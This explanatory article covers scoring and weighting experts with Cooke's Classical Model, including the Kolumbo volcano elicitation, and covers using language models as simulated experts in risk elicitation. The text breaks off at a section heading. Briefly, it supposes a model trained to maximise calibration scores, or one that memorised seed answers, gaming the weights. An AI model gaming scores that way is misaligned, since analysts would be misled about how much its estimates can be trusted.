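# Scoring and weighting AI systems as experts in risk elicitation

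## What risk elicitation is and how AI systems came into it

Risk elicitation means asking specialists to estimate probabilities about a hazard when there are too few measurements to calculate them. Analysts use it for nuclear plants, food safety, volcanoes, sea-level rise and, more recently, harm from artificial intelligence. The specialists follow a fixed procedure that leaves a record, and the analysts enter the estimates into a risk model or pass them to decision-makers. Some analysts now put the same questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and must decide how much weight to give the answers.

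The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), one of the standard manuals, distinguishes between information and judgment as things an analyst might want from an expert. Two experts who both know a piece of information, such as a published measurement, will give the same answer. A judgment is an estimate of something nobody has measured, together with a realistic idea of how far off the estimate may be. Elicitation is mostly about judgment. It needs a formal procedure because psychologists have found that people's unaided judgments are often biased, especially in how much uncertainty they admit.

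### The Kolumbo elicitation

Kolumbo is a submarine volcano in the Aegean Sea, a few kilometres from the island of Santorini. Its central cone erupted in 1650, sending a tsunami and a cloud of poisonous gas onto the island. More than 80,000 people may now be exposed there in the tourist season, according to the hazard assessment *Future eruptions of the Kolumbo volcanic field*. Planners want to know how likely another eruption is in the next 30 years, but they can't calculate a frequency from a single well-documented eruption.

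So the scientists asked specialists. *The Kolumbo Volcanic Field, Greece* (Bevilacqua, de' Michieli Vitturi and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 15 of them, who took part in two workshops in 2023, one on Santorini and one in Pisa. The exercise had 20 seed questions and 64 target questions in 17 subject groups, according to *Software-driven structured expert judgment* (Tadini, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2026).

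A target question is about the hazard itself, and the analyst wants an estimate because they don't know the answer. The Kolumbo targets include the volume of magma that came out in 1650, the number of days of warning before a future eruption, and the chance that a gas cloud would travel more than 15 km. A seed question comes from the same field, but the analyst already knows the answer and the expert does not. *Questionnaires adopted in the Kolumbo elicitation*, by Bevilacqua, de' Michieli Vitturi and colleagues, includes a seed question on how many earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or more the International Seismological Centre reported within 30 km of the volcano between 1910 and 2010. Another is about how high the tsunami from the 2022 Hunga Tonga eruption ran up on an island 75 km away. The team discarded one of the 20 seed questions, about sulphur dioxide from the same eruption, because its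 wording was ambiguous. Seeds can also concern the near future. For a study of air temperature, TU Delft's teaching page *How does the questionnaire for an structure expert judgment elicitation look like?* suggests next Saturday's maximum temperature.

For every question, seed or target, the specialists gave their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Each quantile is the value that the expert thinks the true answer has that chance of falling below. An expert who gives 1, 2 and 5 cubic kilometres for the 1650 eruption therefore sees a 5% chance that the volume was under 1, a 50% chance that it was under 2, and a 90% chance that it was between 1 and 5. Few people can state a whole probability distribution, so the analyst asks for a few quantiles and builds a distribution that matches them.

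The analysts used the seed answers to weight the specialists, and the weights changed some results considerably. *Mean and percentile values of the target answers in the Kolumbo elicitation*, by Bevilacqua, de' Michieli Vitturi and colleagues, lists each combined answer twice, once with all specialists counted equally and once with weights from the seed questions. With the weights, the median estimate for the volume of the 1650 eruption rises from 2.0 to 2.5 cubic kilometres. The median for the chance of an eruption within 30 years barely changes, from 0.68% to 0.75%, while the 95% quantile drops from 18% to 14%. (The 5% quantile is less certain because the table gives 0.0095% and the hazard assessment gives 0.4%.) Weighting alone cuts the median estimate for the length of the next eruption from 48 days to 10, a difference that would matter to an emergency planner.

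### Quantities and events

The magma volume is an uncertain quantity, and quantiles are the natural way to answer. For an event, which either happens or does not, the natural answer is one probability. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) opens with examples of both a quantity (how much the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100) and an event (whether a ransomware attack on a regional hospital succeeds).

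Quantity estimates and event probabilities need different checks. If somebody measures a quantity, the analyst can see whether the true value falls inside the expert's 90% interval, and can count how often this happens over 20 such questions. One successful attack doesn't show that an expert was wrong to give it a 10% chance, so the analyst needs many events with similar stated probabilities to see whether about one in ten of them happened. For both kinds of question, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration.

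In practice the two kinds of question can overlap, as they did at Kolumbo. The team asked for three quantiles even on events, so each specialist gave a low, a middle and a high value for the probability of an eruption within 30 years. This treats the probability as an uncertain quantity, but one that nobody will ever observe. Whether or not the volcano erupts by 2053, the outcome will not show whether the probability was 0.75% or 14%. The specialists' weights came from seed questions that all have a definite number for an answer, and the analysts then applied those weights to both kinds of question.

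Lorenz and Fritz face the same difficulty in cybersecurity. The chance that an attacker with given skills breaks into a given kind of target is a rate under stated assumptions, and almost any single attack is compatible with a wide range of rates. In ordinary forecasting, by contrast, the outcome eventually becomes known and someone can score the forecast against it.

### Three ways of combining experts

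With 15 specialists, the analyst has 15 answers to each question, but a risk model usually needs one. The EFSA manual sets out three procedures for arriving at a single answer, and there are others. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five for use in health care.

RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Without meeting, each expert reads the same briefing and submits an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the group agrees and what the outliers argued, and the experts revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the estimates settle. Anonymity is meant to keep a senior or forceful expert from swaying the others, but it also prevents experts from questioning each other directly.

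In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts meet with a facilitator. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) describe the steps in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. The experts practise on a toy problem, declare their interests and evidence, and then privately write down their own values. They start with the lowest and highest plausible values, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's values, shows all the curves, and asks the group to discuss them and agree on one. Because the experts may not be able to truly agree, the facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion.

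The mathematician Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which the Kolumbo team used, combines experts' judgments by calculation instead of asking the experts to agree. The analyst gives each expert two scores on the seed questions. Statistical accuracy reflects whether the true values fall between the expert's quantiles about as often as the expert said they would. The information score rewards concentrated distributions. The product of the two scores is the expert's performance weight, and the weighted average of all the experts' distributions is the pooled distribution, which Cooke calls the "decision maker". *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) calls the method distinctive among elicitation protocols for being empirically controlled, meaning that it tests the experts before relying on them. The EFSA manual describes unequal weighting as controversial,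 and the obvious alternative is to give every expert the same weight.

### How analysts question a language model

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of every word or word fragment that could come next. Its developers set its many billions of internal numbers by training it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions. To write an answer, the software picks a word or fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. When an analyst asks for the probability of an eruption and the model replies "2%", it has generated those characters in the same way as any other text. The model has no table where the analyst could look up that probability.

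Asking is therefore a matter of writing a prompt. Lorenz and Fritz use one in two parts. The first explains the Delphi process, assigns the model a persona (a description of the expert it is to play) and fixes the form of the reply: an estimate, a plausible range and the reasons. The second part contains the question and the evidence. For an event the prompt can ask for a single percentage, and for a quantity it can ask for the same three quantiles that the volcanologists filled in. Lorenz and Fritz write the estimate of simulated expert *j* in round *r* as

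$$\hat{q}_j^{(r)} = M(Q, E, \pi_j, F^{(r-1)})$$

where *M* is the language model, *Q* the question, *E* the evidence, $\pi_j$ the persona and $F^{(r-1)}$ the summary of the previous round, which is empty at the start. A language model also plays the facilitator and writes the summaries. Nothing differs between two panelists in the first round except the persona. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows a similar plan for cyber attacks, and gives each simulated expert a detailed profile so that the answers will differ more. Several models, or one model in several roles, answering the same questions make up an AI panel.

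A model asked the same question twice may well give different numbers. The software normally picks each fragment of text at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model computes. Many models also write out their reasoning before the answer, so an early difference in wording can lead to a different argument and a different number. Rephrasing the question or switching to a newer version of the model can change the answer too. Analysts deal with this variation by running the question several times and taking the mean or median.

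The scatter between runs shows how stable a model's output is, but analysts can easily mistake it for the model's uncertainty about the hazard. If ten runs all give estimates between 11% and 13%, the true chance could still be 40%. The model's quantiles express that uncertainty separately, and the analyst can check them against seed questions.

### Why risk analysts turned to AI systems

The first reasons for using AI systems were cost and speed. According to figures Lorenz and Fritz collected, a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. NUREG-1150, the American assessment of five nuclear plants, took several hundred experts and several years. There is also seldom money to call the panel back when new evidence turns up, whereas an analyst can rerun a prompt the same afternoon. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) likewise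 starts from the cost and slowness of expert interviews in medicine, finance and engineering.

Estimating the risks of AI itself is also limited by a shortage of qualified people, which money does not solve. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modeling. Participants held that a useful estimate takes someone who knows both the hazard and the state of AI, and that such people are rare even among experts. Good general forecasters might fill part of the gap, but the participants doubted that this would work for questions as technical as how much a given AI capability helps with one step of a cyber attack.

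A single project can require many estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyber attacks, each of which needs numbers for how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of these models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The team used simulated experts to produce estimates at the scale the project needed, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

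The workshop participants wanted to see simulated experts tested, and some were uneasy about using them at all. The method is new and has had little validation, and policymakers may not trust the numbers even where they are good. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the systems giving the estimates are of the same kind as the systems under assessment. Circularity seems a serious problem when a model estimates the danger of AI-assisted hacking, but much less of one when it estimates the volume of an eruption. The lack of validation affects both uses, and it matters more as estimates become easier to get, because one untested source can end up supplying hundreds of numbers in the same risk model.

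### Scoring and weighting as separate steps

The Classical Model already provides a test for human experts. Using it on AI systems raises the questions of whether an analyst may score them the same way and whether those scores may then determine how much weight their answers get.

Scoring works only if the system does not already have the answers. The Kolumbo seed questions came largely from catalogues and published studies. A volcanologist at a workshop has to estimate the number of earthquakes near the volcano, but a language model may have been trained on the catalogue or be able to find it with a search tool. Weighting also requires that good scores on the seed questions predict good answers on the target questions, and that the panel members differ enough for the weights to matter. An analyst could reasonably accept scoring but not weighting, and publish the scores, drop the models that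 fail badly and average the rest equally.

Researchers have already tried parts of this. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) scores language models on seed questions and weights them by the results, but on a multiple-choice benchmark where every question has an answer key. Lorenz and Fritz work on real hazards. When they repeated a human study of sea-level rise with an AI panel, they combined the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles using the equal-weight version of Cooke's method, which does not weight experts by performance.

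## How experts are scored and turned into weights

The Classical Model scores an expert using only the expert's quantiles and the true answers to the seed questions, so an analyst can score a language model in the same way as a person. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, allows the expert to be "a human assessor, a computer code, or some combination of the two".

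### Statistical accuracy

The 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible values into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. These probabilities are the same for every question, so the analyst can add up results from questions about earthquakes, tsunamis and gas. If the expert's probabilities are right, about one of the true values for 20 seed questions should land in the lowest bin, about nine in each middle bin and about one in the highest.

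Suppose the actual counts are 2, 8, 7 and 3. Fifteen of the 20 true values fell inside the 90% intervals, which is a coverage of 75%. The expert may be overconfident, or may have had bad luck on a few questions. Statistical accuracy measures how easily luck alone could explain the mismatch. Let *p* stand for the four expected shares and *s* for the four observed ones. The analyst computes the relative information of *s* with respect to *p*,

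$$I(s;p)=\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

which is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. An empty bin contributes zero.

| Bin | Expected share *p* | Count | Observed share *s* | *s* ln(*s*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.0693 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 8 | 0.40 | −0.0471 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 7 | 0.35 | −0.0880 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.1648 |

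The last column adds up to 0.0990. The test statistic is 2*N* times this sum, where *N* is the number of seed questions, so here it is 2 × 20 × 0.0990 = 3.96.

The analyst then needs to know how often chance would produce a statistic that large if the expert's probabilities were right. With many independent seeds, the statistic follows a standard curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. (There are three and not four because the counts must add up to *N*, so any three of them fix the fourth.) Statistical accuracy, written *C*, is the probability that the curve assigns to a result at least as large as the observed one:

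$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\,I(s;p)\right), \qquad P(\chi^2_3 \ge x)=\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\sqrt{x/2}\right)+\sqrt{\frac{2x}{\pi}}\,e^{-x/2}$$

Here erfc is the complementary error function. At *x* = 3.96 the two terms are 0.047 and 0.219, so *C* is about 0.27. An expert whose probabilities were exactly right would do this badly or worse in about 27% of such tests. Coverage of 75% on 20 questions is therefore only weak evidence of overconfidence.

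Other patterns on 20 seeds give very different scores:

| Counts in the four bins | Coverage | Statistic | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 7, 3 | 75% | 3.96 | 0.27 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 100% | 4.21 | 0.24 |
| 1, 0, 18, 1 | 90% | 24.95 | 0.00002 |
| 6, 4, 4, 6 | 40% | 30.03 | 0.000001 |

The expert with counts 1, 0, 18 and 1 has perfect coverage but loses points because their medians are almost always too low. Intervals that are too wide also lower the score, so an expert whose intervals contain all 20 values scores slightly worse than one whose intervals miss five.

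Cooke uses the p-value to measure how well the data support an expert's probabilities, whereas statisticians normally use it to decide whether to reject a hypothesis. A high p-value does not mean that the expert is probably right. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) also warn against reading much into moderate differences between scores. They describe two experts who answer ten seed questions identically except for four medians. One expert gets those four medians exactly right and scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. The more accurate expert scores lower because a true value equal to the median is counted in the bin below it, which leaves that bin too full. Hanea and Nane would call both experts well calibrated and would treat a difference as meaningful only when one score drops below about 0.05. But the performance weights are calculated from the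 scores themselves, so if both experts had the same information score, the less accurate one would get about twice the weight.

The same quirk could affect a language model that had memorised the seed answers. If it gave the exact answers as its medians, all 20 values would land in one bin and its statistical accuracy would be about 0.0000005. If it rounded slightly, so that half the answers fell just above its medians and half just below, its statistical accuracy would be 0.24. Its intervals would also be very narrow, so it would probably get a large weight.

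The chi-square curve is also a rough approximation when there are few seeds. Hanea and Nane simulated the statistic for a perfectly calibrated expert and found that its distribution was far from the curve with ten seeds and close to it with 100. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* reports simulations in which only 2.9% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on ten independent seeds, where an exact test would give 5%. The errors can be much larger when the seeds are related. If ten questions ask for the temperature at ten weather stations on the same unusually hot day, most of the true values may fall in the upper bins, and a good expert would then get a low score because of one unusual day.

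### The information score

Experts could protect their statistical accuracy by giving wide intervals, and a risk model can do little with an estimate between 1 and 1,000. The second score therefore measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are. To compute it, the analyst needs a whole distribution for each question, and builds one by spreading the probability evenly within each bin. This is the distribution that adds the least to what the expert actually stated. The analyst compares it with a background distribution that is flat over the whole range of plausible values:

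$$I_j=\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the share of the range that bin *k* takes up on question *j*. The expert's information score is the average of $I_j$ over all seed questions.

Take a question where the range runs from 0 to 100 and the expert gives 20, 40 and 60. The bins then take up 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 of the range, and

$$I_j = 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.2}+0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.2}+0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.2}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.4}$$

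$$= -0.069+0.365+0.365-0.104 = 0.56$$

Halving the width of the interval, to 30, 40 and 50, raises the score to 1.15. Cooke's rule of thumb is that twice the information corresponds roughly to half the distance between the outer quantiles. The score also depends on how the probability is spread within the interval. In an example from Hanea and Nane, an expert who gives 15, 17 and 75 scores about the same as one who gives 40, 50 and 60. The first expert's 90% interval is three times as wide, but 45% of the probability is between 15 and 17.

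The true value doesn't enter the information score except through the range, so an expert can score highly while being completely wrong. The analyst sets the range by taking the lowest and highest values among all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, if it is known. If these are *L* and *U*, the range is

$$[\,L-k(U-L),\; U+k(U-L)\,]$$

where *k* is usually 10%. For percentages the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. When the answers span several orders of magnitude, the usual choice is a background that is flat on a logarithmic scale.

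Because the range depends on everyone's quantiles, one panelist's answer can change the scores of all the others. Suppose another panelist gives an upper quantile so high that the range in the example becomes 0 to 1,000. The expert who said 20, 40 and 60 now scores 2.70 on that question instead of 0.56, and the one who said 30, 40 and 50 scores 3.30 instead of 1.15. Both look much better informed, but the narrower answer now scores only 22% higher than the wider one, when before it scored about twice as high. In an AI panel, a single model that answers in the wrong unit could have this effect. Information scores from different panels are also not comparable, because each panel's range depends on its own members' answers.

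### From scores to weights

The weight of expert *e* is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off α:

$$w_e \propto C_e \times I_e \times \mathbf{1}\{C_e \ge \alpha\}$$

The last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The analyst divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the weights add up to 1. In the following panel, expert B is the expert from the earlier examples, with an average information score of 0.56. The cut-off is low enough to include everyone.

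| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3000 | 66.2% |
| B | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.1512 | 33.4% |
| C | 0.001 | 1.8 | 0.0018 | 0.4% |

Expert C is three times as informative as the others but gets almost no weight. C would need an information score of 151 to match B's weight, and the highest score Hanea and Nane found among 322 experts was 3.81. Cooke designed the scores to work this way. Information usually varies by less than a factor of three within a panel, while statistical accuracy varies over several orders of magnitude, so the product of the two depends mostly on accuracy. Information matters mainly between experts with similar accuracy. A and B have nearly the same information, so A gets twice B's weight almost entirely because A's accuracy score is 0.5 and B's is 0.27. Hanea and Nane would regard that difference as too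 small to mean much.

The pooled distribution for a question is the weighted average of the experts' distributions:

$$f_{\text{pool}}(x)=\sum_e w_e\, f_e(x)$$

The analyst averages the experts' probabilities rather than their quantiles. Suppose two experts have equal weight and a range of 0 to 100, and one gives quantiles of 10, 20 and 30 while the other gives 70, 80 and 90. Averaging the quantiles gives 40, 50 and 60, a narrow interval around values that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two humps and a 90% interval from about 11 to 89, which preserves the disagreement. Averaging quantiles is easier and fairly common, but *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the resulting combinations had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies.

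Analysts can also compute separate weights for each question, called item weights. Each expert's statistical accuracy stays the same, but the information score comes from that question alone. Experts who know little about a quantity can then lower their own weight by giving a wide interval. This only helps if they recognise which questions they know little about. Cooke mentions anecdotal evidence that item weights work better when experts have had more training in giving probabilities. With a language model, the analyst would need to check that its intervals are wider on questions where its errors are larger.

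### Choosing the cut-off

The theory behind the weights requires a cut-off above zero but doesn't specify a value. The analyst usually tries each expert's statistical accuracy as the cut-off. For the panel above, cut-offs of 0.001, 0.27 and 0.5 produce a pool of all three experts, a pool of A and B, and A alone. The analyst reads off each pool's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles on the seed questions, scores the pool as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off with the highest product of accuracy and information. Cooke (2008) says in *Response to discussants* that the statistician Simon French suggested this approach when the theory was finished but nobody knew what to do about the cut-off.

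Cooke writes that the procedure typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Some analysts dislike this, and the volcanologist Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these studies, prefers a cut-off low enough to give every expert some weight. A third option is a conventional cut-off such as 0.05 or 0.01.

Experts with zero weight still affect the result, because their quantiles help set the range. In a study of ice sheets that Hanea and Nane re-examined, the best pool gave weight to only two experts, but removing an expert with zero weight lowered the pool's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. They also describe a defence study in which three experts tied for the highest accuracy. A cut-off can't separate tied experts, so the procedure combined all three, and the resulting pool performed worse than any of them alone. This problem could be common in AI panels if several models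 miss the same seed questions and end up with identical counts.

The choice can also depend on a few answers. Cooke routinely removes one seed question at a time and recalculates, and reports that with ten seeds the pool's statistical accuracy often changes by a factor of two or three. Because the same questions determine both the weights and the pool's score, a good score doesn't by itself show that the weights will help on other questions.

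### Whether the weights reward honest answers

Experts who know how the analyst will score them might shade their answers to get a higher weight. A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts get their best expected score by stating what they believe and by no other answer. The Brier score, a common rule for events, has this property. If *r* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is $(r-o)^2$, and lower is better. For an expert who believes the probability is *q*, the expected score is

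$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2=(r-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The expert can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when *r* = *q*. A rule that used the plain distance between *r* and *o* would not be proper. An expert who believed the chance was 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, and so would do better by exaggerating.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the Classical Model gives experts a reason to be honest on each question. Cooke claims only that the weights are strictly proper in the long run. If an expert states false quantiles on enough questions, too many true values fall in the wrong bins, statistical accuracy drops below the cut-off and the expert's weight becomes zero. The cut-off is necessary because the information score has no upper limit, so extremely narrow distributions could otherwise, in principle, make up for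 terrible accuracy. The proof also assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent. It doesn't cover cases where the analyst sets the cut-off after seeing the scores, low enough to keep every expert in.

Real studies have perhaps 10 or 20 seed questions, and with so few the scoring rule is not proper, meaning that an expert can raise their expected score by misstating their beliefs. In the extreme case of one seed, statistical accuracy is 0.66 if the true value lands in a middle bin and 0.11 if it lands in an outer one. Suppose an expert believes the quantiles are 20, 40 and 60, on a range of 0 to 100. If the expert states those quantiles, the interval from 20 to 60 has a 90% chance of containing the value, so expected accuracy is 0.61. Multiplying by the information score of 0.56 gives 0.34. If the expert states 30, 40 and 50 instead, the interval has only a 45% chance of containing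 the value and expected accuracy falls to 0.36, but the information score rises to 1.15 and the product to 0.41.

The incentive shrinks quickly with more seed questions. On 20 seeds, the same exaggeration would typically leave 11 values outside the intervals and lower statistical accuracy to about 0.00002. With ten seeds and no cut-off, this expert does best by narrowing every interval by about 4%, which raises the expected product by only about 1%. The objection is correct, but the gain from cheating is small compared with the effect of luck on the scores.

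Incentives matter even less for a language model that is only answering a prompt, since it has no fee or reputation to protect. They would matter if developers trained a model to maximise these scores, because training would favour the highest-scoring answers whether or not they were honest.

### Scoring questions one at a time

An analyst who wants a strictly proper rule on any number of seeds can score each question separately and take the average. For quantities, one option is to fit a smooth curve to the three quantiles and take the logarithm of its height at the true value. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) scores experts this way on 11 questions. Changing units, say from metres to kilometres, adds the same amount to every expert's score, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The result does depend on the shape of the fitted curve, especially beyond the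 outer quantiles, where the expert gave no information about the shape.

Another option for quantities is the interval score, where lower is better. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside. An interval from 1 to 5 scores 4 if it contains the true value and 44 if the true value is 7. The score is in the question's units, so the analyst can't sensibly add a result in kilometres to one in days. The continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole distribution with the true value, has the same problem.

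Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, rescale the continuous ranked probability score to remove its units. Their version depends only on how far the true value lies from the expert's median, measured in the expert's own probabilities, and not on whether it lies above or below. It therefore doesn't detect experts who consistently guess too low or too high, whereas Cooke's statistical accuracy measure does.

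Cooke's main objection to scoring questions one at a time is that rewarding honesty is different from rewarding quality. His example has two forecasters who each give 1,000 daily probabilities of rain, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. For the first forecaster it rains on exactly 5% of the days with a 5% forecast, on 15% of the days with a 15% forecast, and so on. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with any forecast below 50% and on 99% of the others. Nane and Cooke calculate average Brier scores of 0.34 and 0.18, so the badly calibrated forecaster wins easily. (They use a version of the score that is twice the one above and runs from 0 to 2.)

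The example is less damaging than it looks, because the second forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones almost perfectly. Anyone with the past record could correct the forecasts and would then much prefer them. But a risk analyst usually enters an expert's probability into a model without correcting it, and then a forecast of 45% for something that happens 1% of the time is dangerous. Which score is better depends on whether somebody will correct the probabilities before using them.

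Colson and Cooke also describe an expert who gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 tosses of an unfamiliar coin. The expert's total Brier score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, so the score alone doesn't show whether the probabilities were wrong. Comparing scores can still show that another expert did better, which is all that weighting requires.

### What changes for event probabilities

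When experts give a single probability for each event, there are no quantiles or bins. Hanea and Nane explain that Cooke proposed a version of the Classical Model for events, but few studies have used it and Excalibur, the standard software, doesn't include it. The event version calculates statistical accuracy differently, needs many more seed questions, and replaces the information score with entropy, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from certainty. Hanea and Nane also advise against mixing questions about quantities and events in one study.

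Analysts mostly score event forecasts with the Brier score or the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. If an expert gives a cyber attack a 10% chance of success and it fails, the Brier score is 0.01 and the logarithmic score is ln 0.9 = −0.11. If it succeeds, the scores are 0.81 and ln 0.1 = −2.30. Both rules are strictly proper. They differ most at the extremes, where an expert who gives 0% to something that happens gets a Brier score of 1 and a logarithmic score of minus infinity. In practice, analysts replace 0% with a very small probability.

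This difference matters for rare hazards. Suppose the true chance is 0.1% and an expert says 1%. The estimate is ten times too high, but its expected Brier score is only 0.00008 worse than that of the right answer, and its expected logarithmic score is 0.0067 worse. Even with the logarithmic score, the analyst would need a very large number of rare events to see the difference.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* describes its weights for language models as "Cooke-style", but they have little in common with Cooke's formula. For each model *i*, the method averages the logarithmic scores on the seed questions to get $S_i$, separately for each subject, and computes

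$$w_i=\frac{e^{\tau S_i}}{\sum_m e^{\tau S_m}}$$

The constant τ, which defaults to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the best models. The method uses no p-value, information score or cut-off.

At τ = 1, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. A model with a geometric mean of 80% gets twice the weight of one with 40%. With Cooke's formula, a few more misses on the seed questions can reduce an expert's weight by a factor of hundreds. The weights for language models are therefore much more even unless the analyst raises τ, and results with these weights are not direct evidence for or against the Classical Model.

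## What decades of human elicitation data show

Nearly all the direct evidence on the Classical Model comes from human experts. Cooke and his collaborators put the experts' answers from past studies online, so other researchers can rescore the experts and try different ways of combining their judgments. The results also provide a baseline for AI systems, because a language model's score means little without specialists' scores on the same kind of test.

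### The database

The data come in two batches. Cooke and Goossens released the first in 2008, with 45 studies conducted through 2006, each with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions. Procedures still varied a lot at the time, so recent work mostly uses the second batch. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analyse 49 studies from after 2006 in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions in total. Most of these studies had about ten seed questions.

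The panels covered a wide range of subjects. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists six panels on volcanoes, six on grants for enrolling children in health insurance, four on antibiotic resistance and two on melting ice sheets. Others answered questions about terrorism, air traffic controllers' errors, cast-iron gas pipes and food prices after Brexit.

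The experts worked under fairly good conditions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, look at the 33 studies finished by March 2015 and note that analysts ran almost all of them in person, either with one expert at a time or in a workshop. Colson and Cooke left out a group of World Health Organization panels because the panels overlapped. The experts on those panels did worse, possibly because they answered remotely.

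### How well experts state their uncertainty

Most of the experts scored badly on statistical accuracy. Of the 320 whom Colson and Cooke scored, only 87 were above 0.05, more than half were below 0.005, and about a third were below 0.0001. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, rescored all 530 experts, including those from newer studies, and found a similar share, 27%, above 0.05. If all the experts had been perfectly calibrated, around 95% would have been above 0.05.

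With ten seeds, the formula for statistical accuracy gives scores like these:

| Counts in the four bins | True values inside the 90% intervals | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 4, 0 | 9 of 10 | 0.68 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 7 of 10 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5 of 10 | 0.014 |
| 4, 2, 1, 3 | 3 of 10 | 0.0001 |

The test is lenient. An expert whose 90% intervals contain only six of the ten true values can still score above 0.05, so an expert who scores below 0.05 has often missed about half. But an expert with good coverage can also score low if their medians are mostly too high or mostly too low, so you can't infer coverage from the score alone.

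Rongen and colleagues come closest to showing directly how often experts' intervals contain the true value. For each of the 6,864 answers in the database, they plot where the true value fell within the expert's distribution. Far too many true values lie in the outer tails, which means that the intervals were too narrow. The paper doesn't give a coverage percentage, so we can say only that typical human coverage is well below 90%.

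*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) used forecasts by 58 people in eight groups on 13 questions about future monitoring results on the Great Barrier Reef. Individually, 23 of the 58 scored above 0.05, and the best scored 0.53. When the analysts averaged the distributions within each group with equal weights, the pooled 90% intervals had a median coverage of 85%. Averaging the quantiles instead gave 77%. Some of the misses were an artefact, because the true answer to two questions was zero and the analysts had replaced zeros in the forecasts with tiny positive numbers. Correcting for this changed the figures to 90% and 76%.

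Scores also vary widely among experts on the same panel. According to Cooke and colleagues, the best score in a study is usually at least 10,000 times the worst. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, in which nine specialists with strong credentials answered 13 seed questions on topics such as the commercial fish catch in 2006. Government agencies published the answers after the elicitation. One expert scored 0.45, another scored 0.10, and the other seven all scored below 0.001.

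Most panels include at least one expert who does well. In about two-thirds of the 33 studies, at least two experts scored above 0.05, though in about a fifth no expert did.

Some of the low scores may be undeserved, since the formula can underrate good experts when seed questions are related. This could happen on a volcano panel with several questions about the same eruption. Nobody has worked out how much of the spread of scores in the database this effect explains.

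### Performance weights against equal weights

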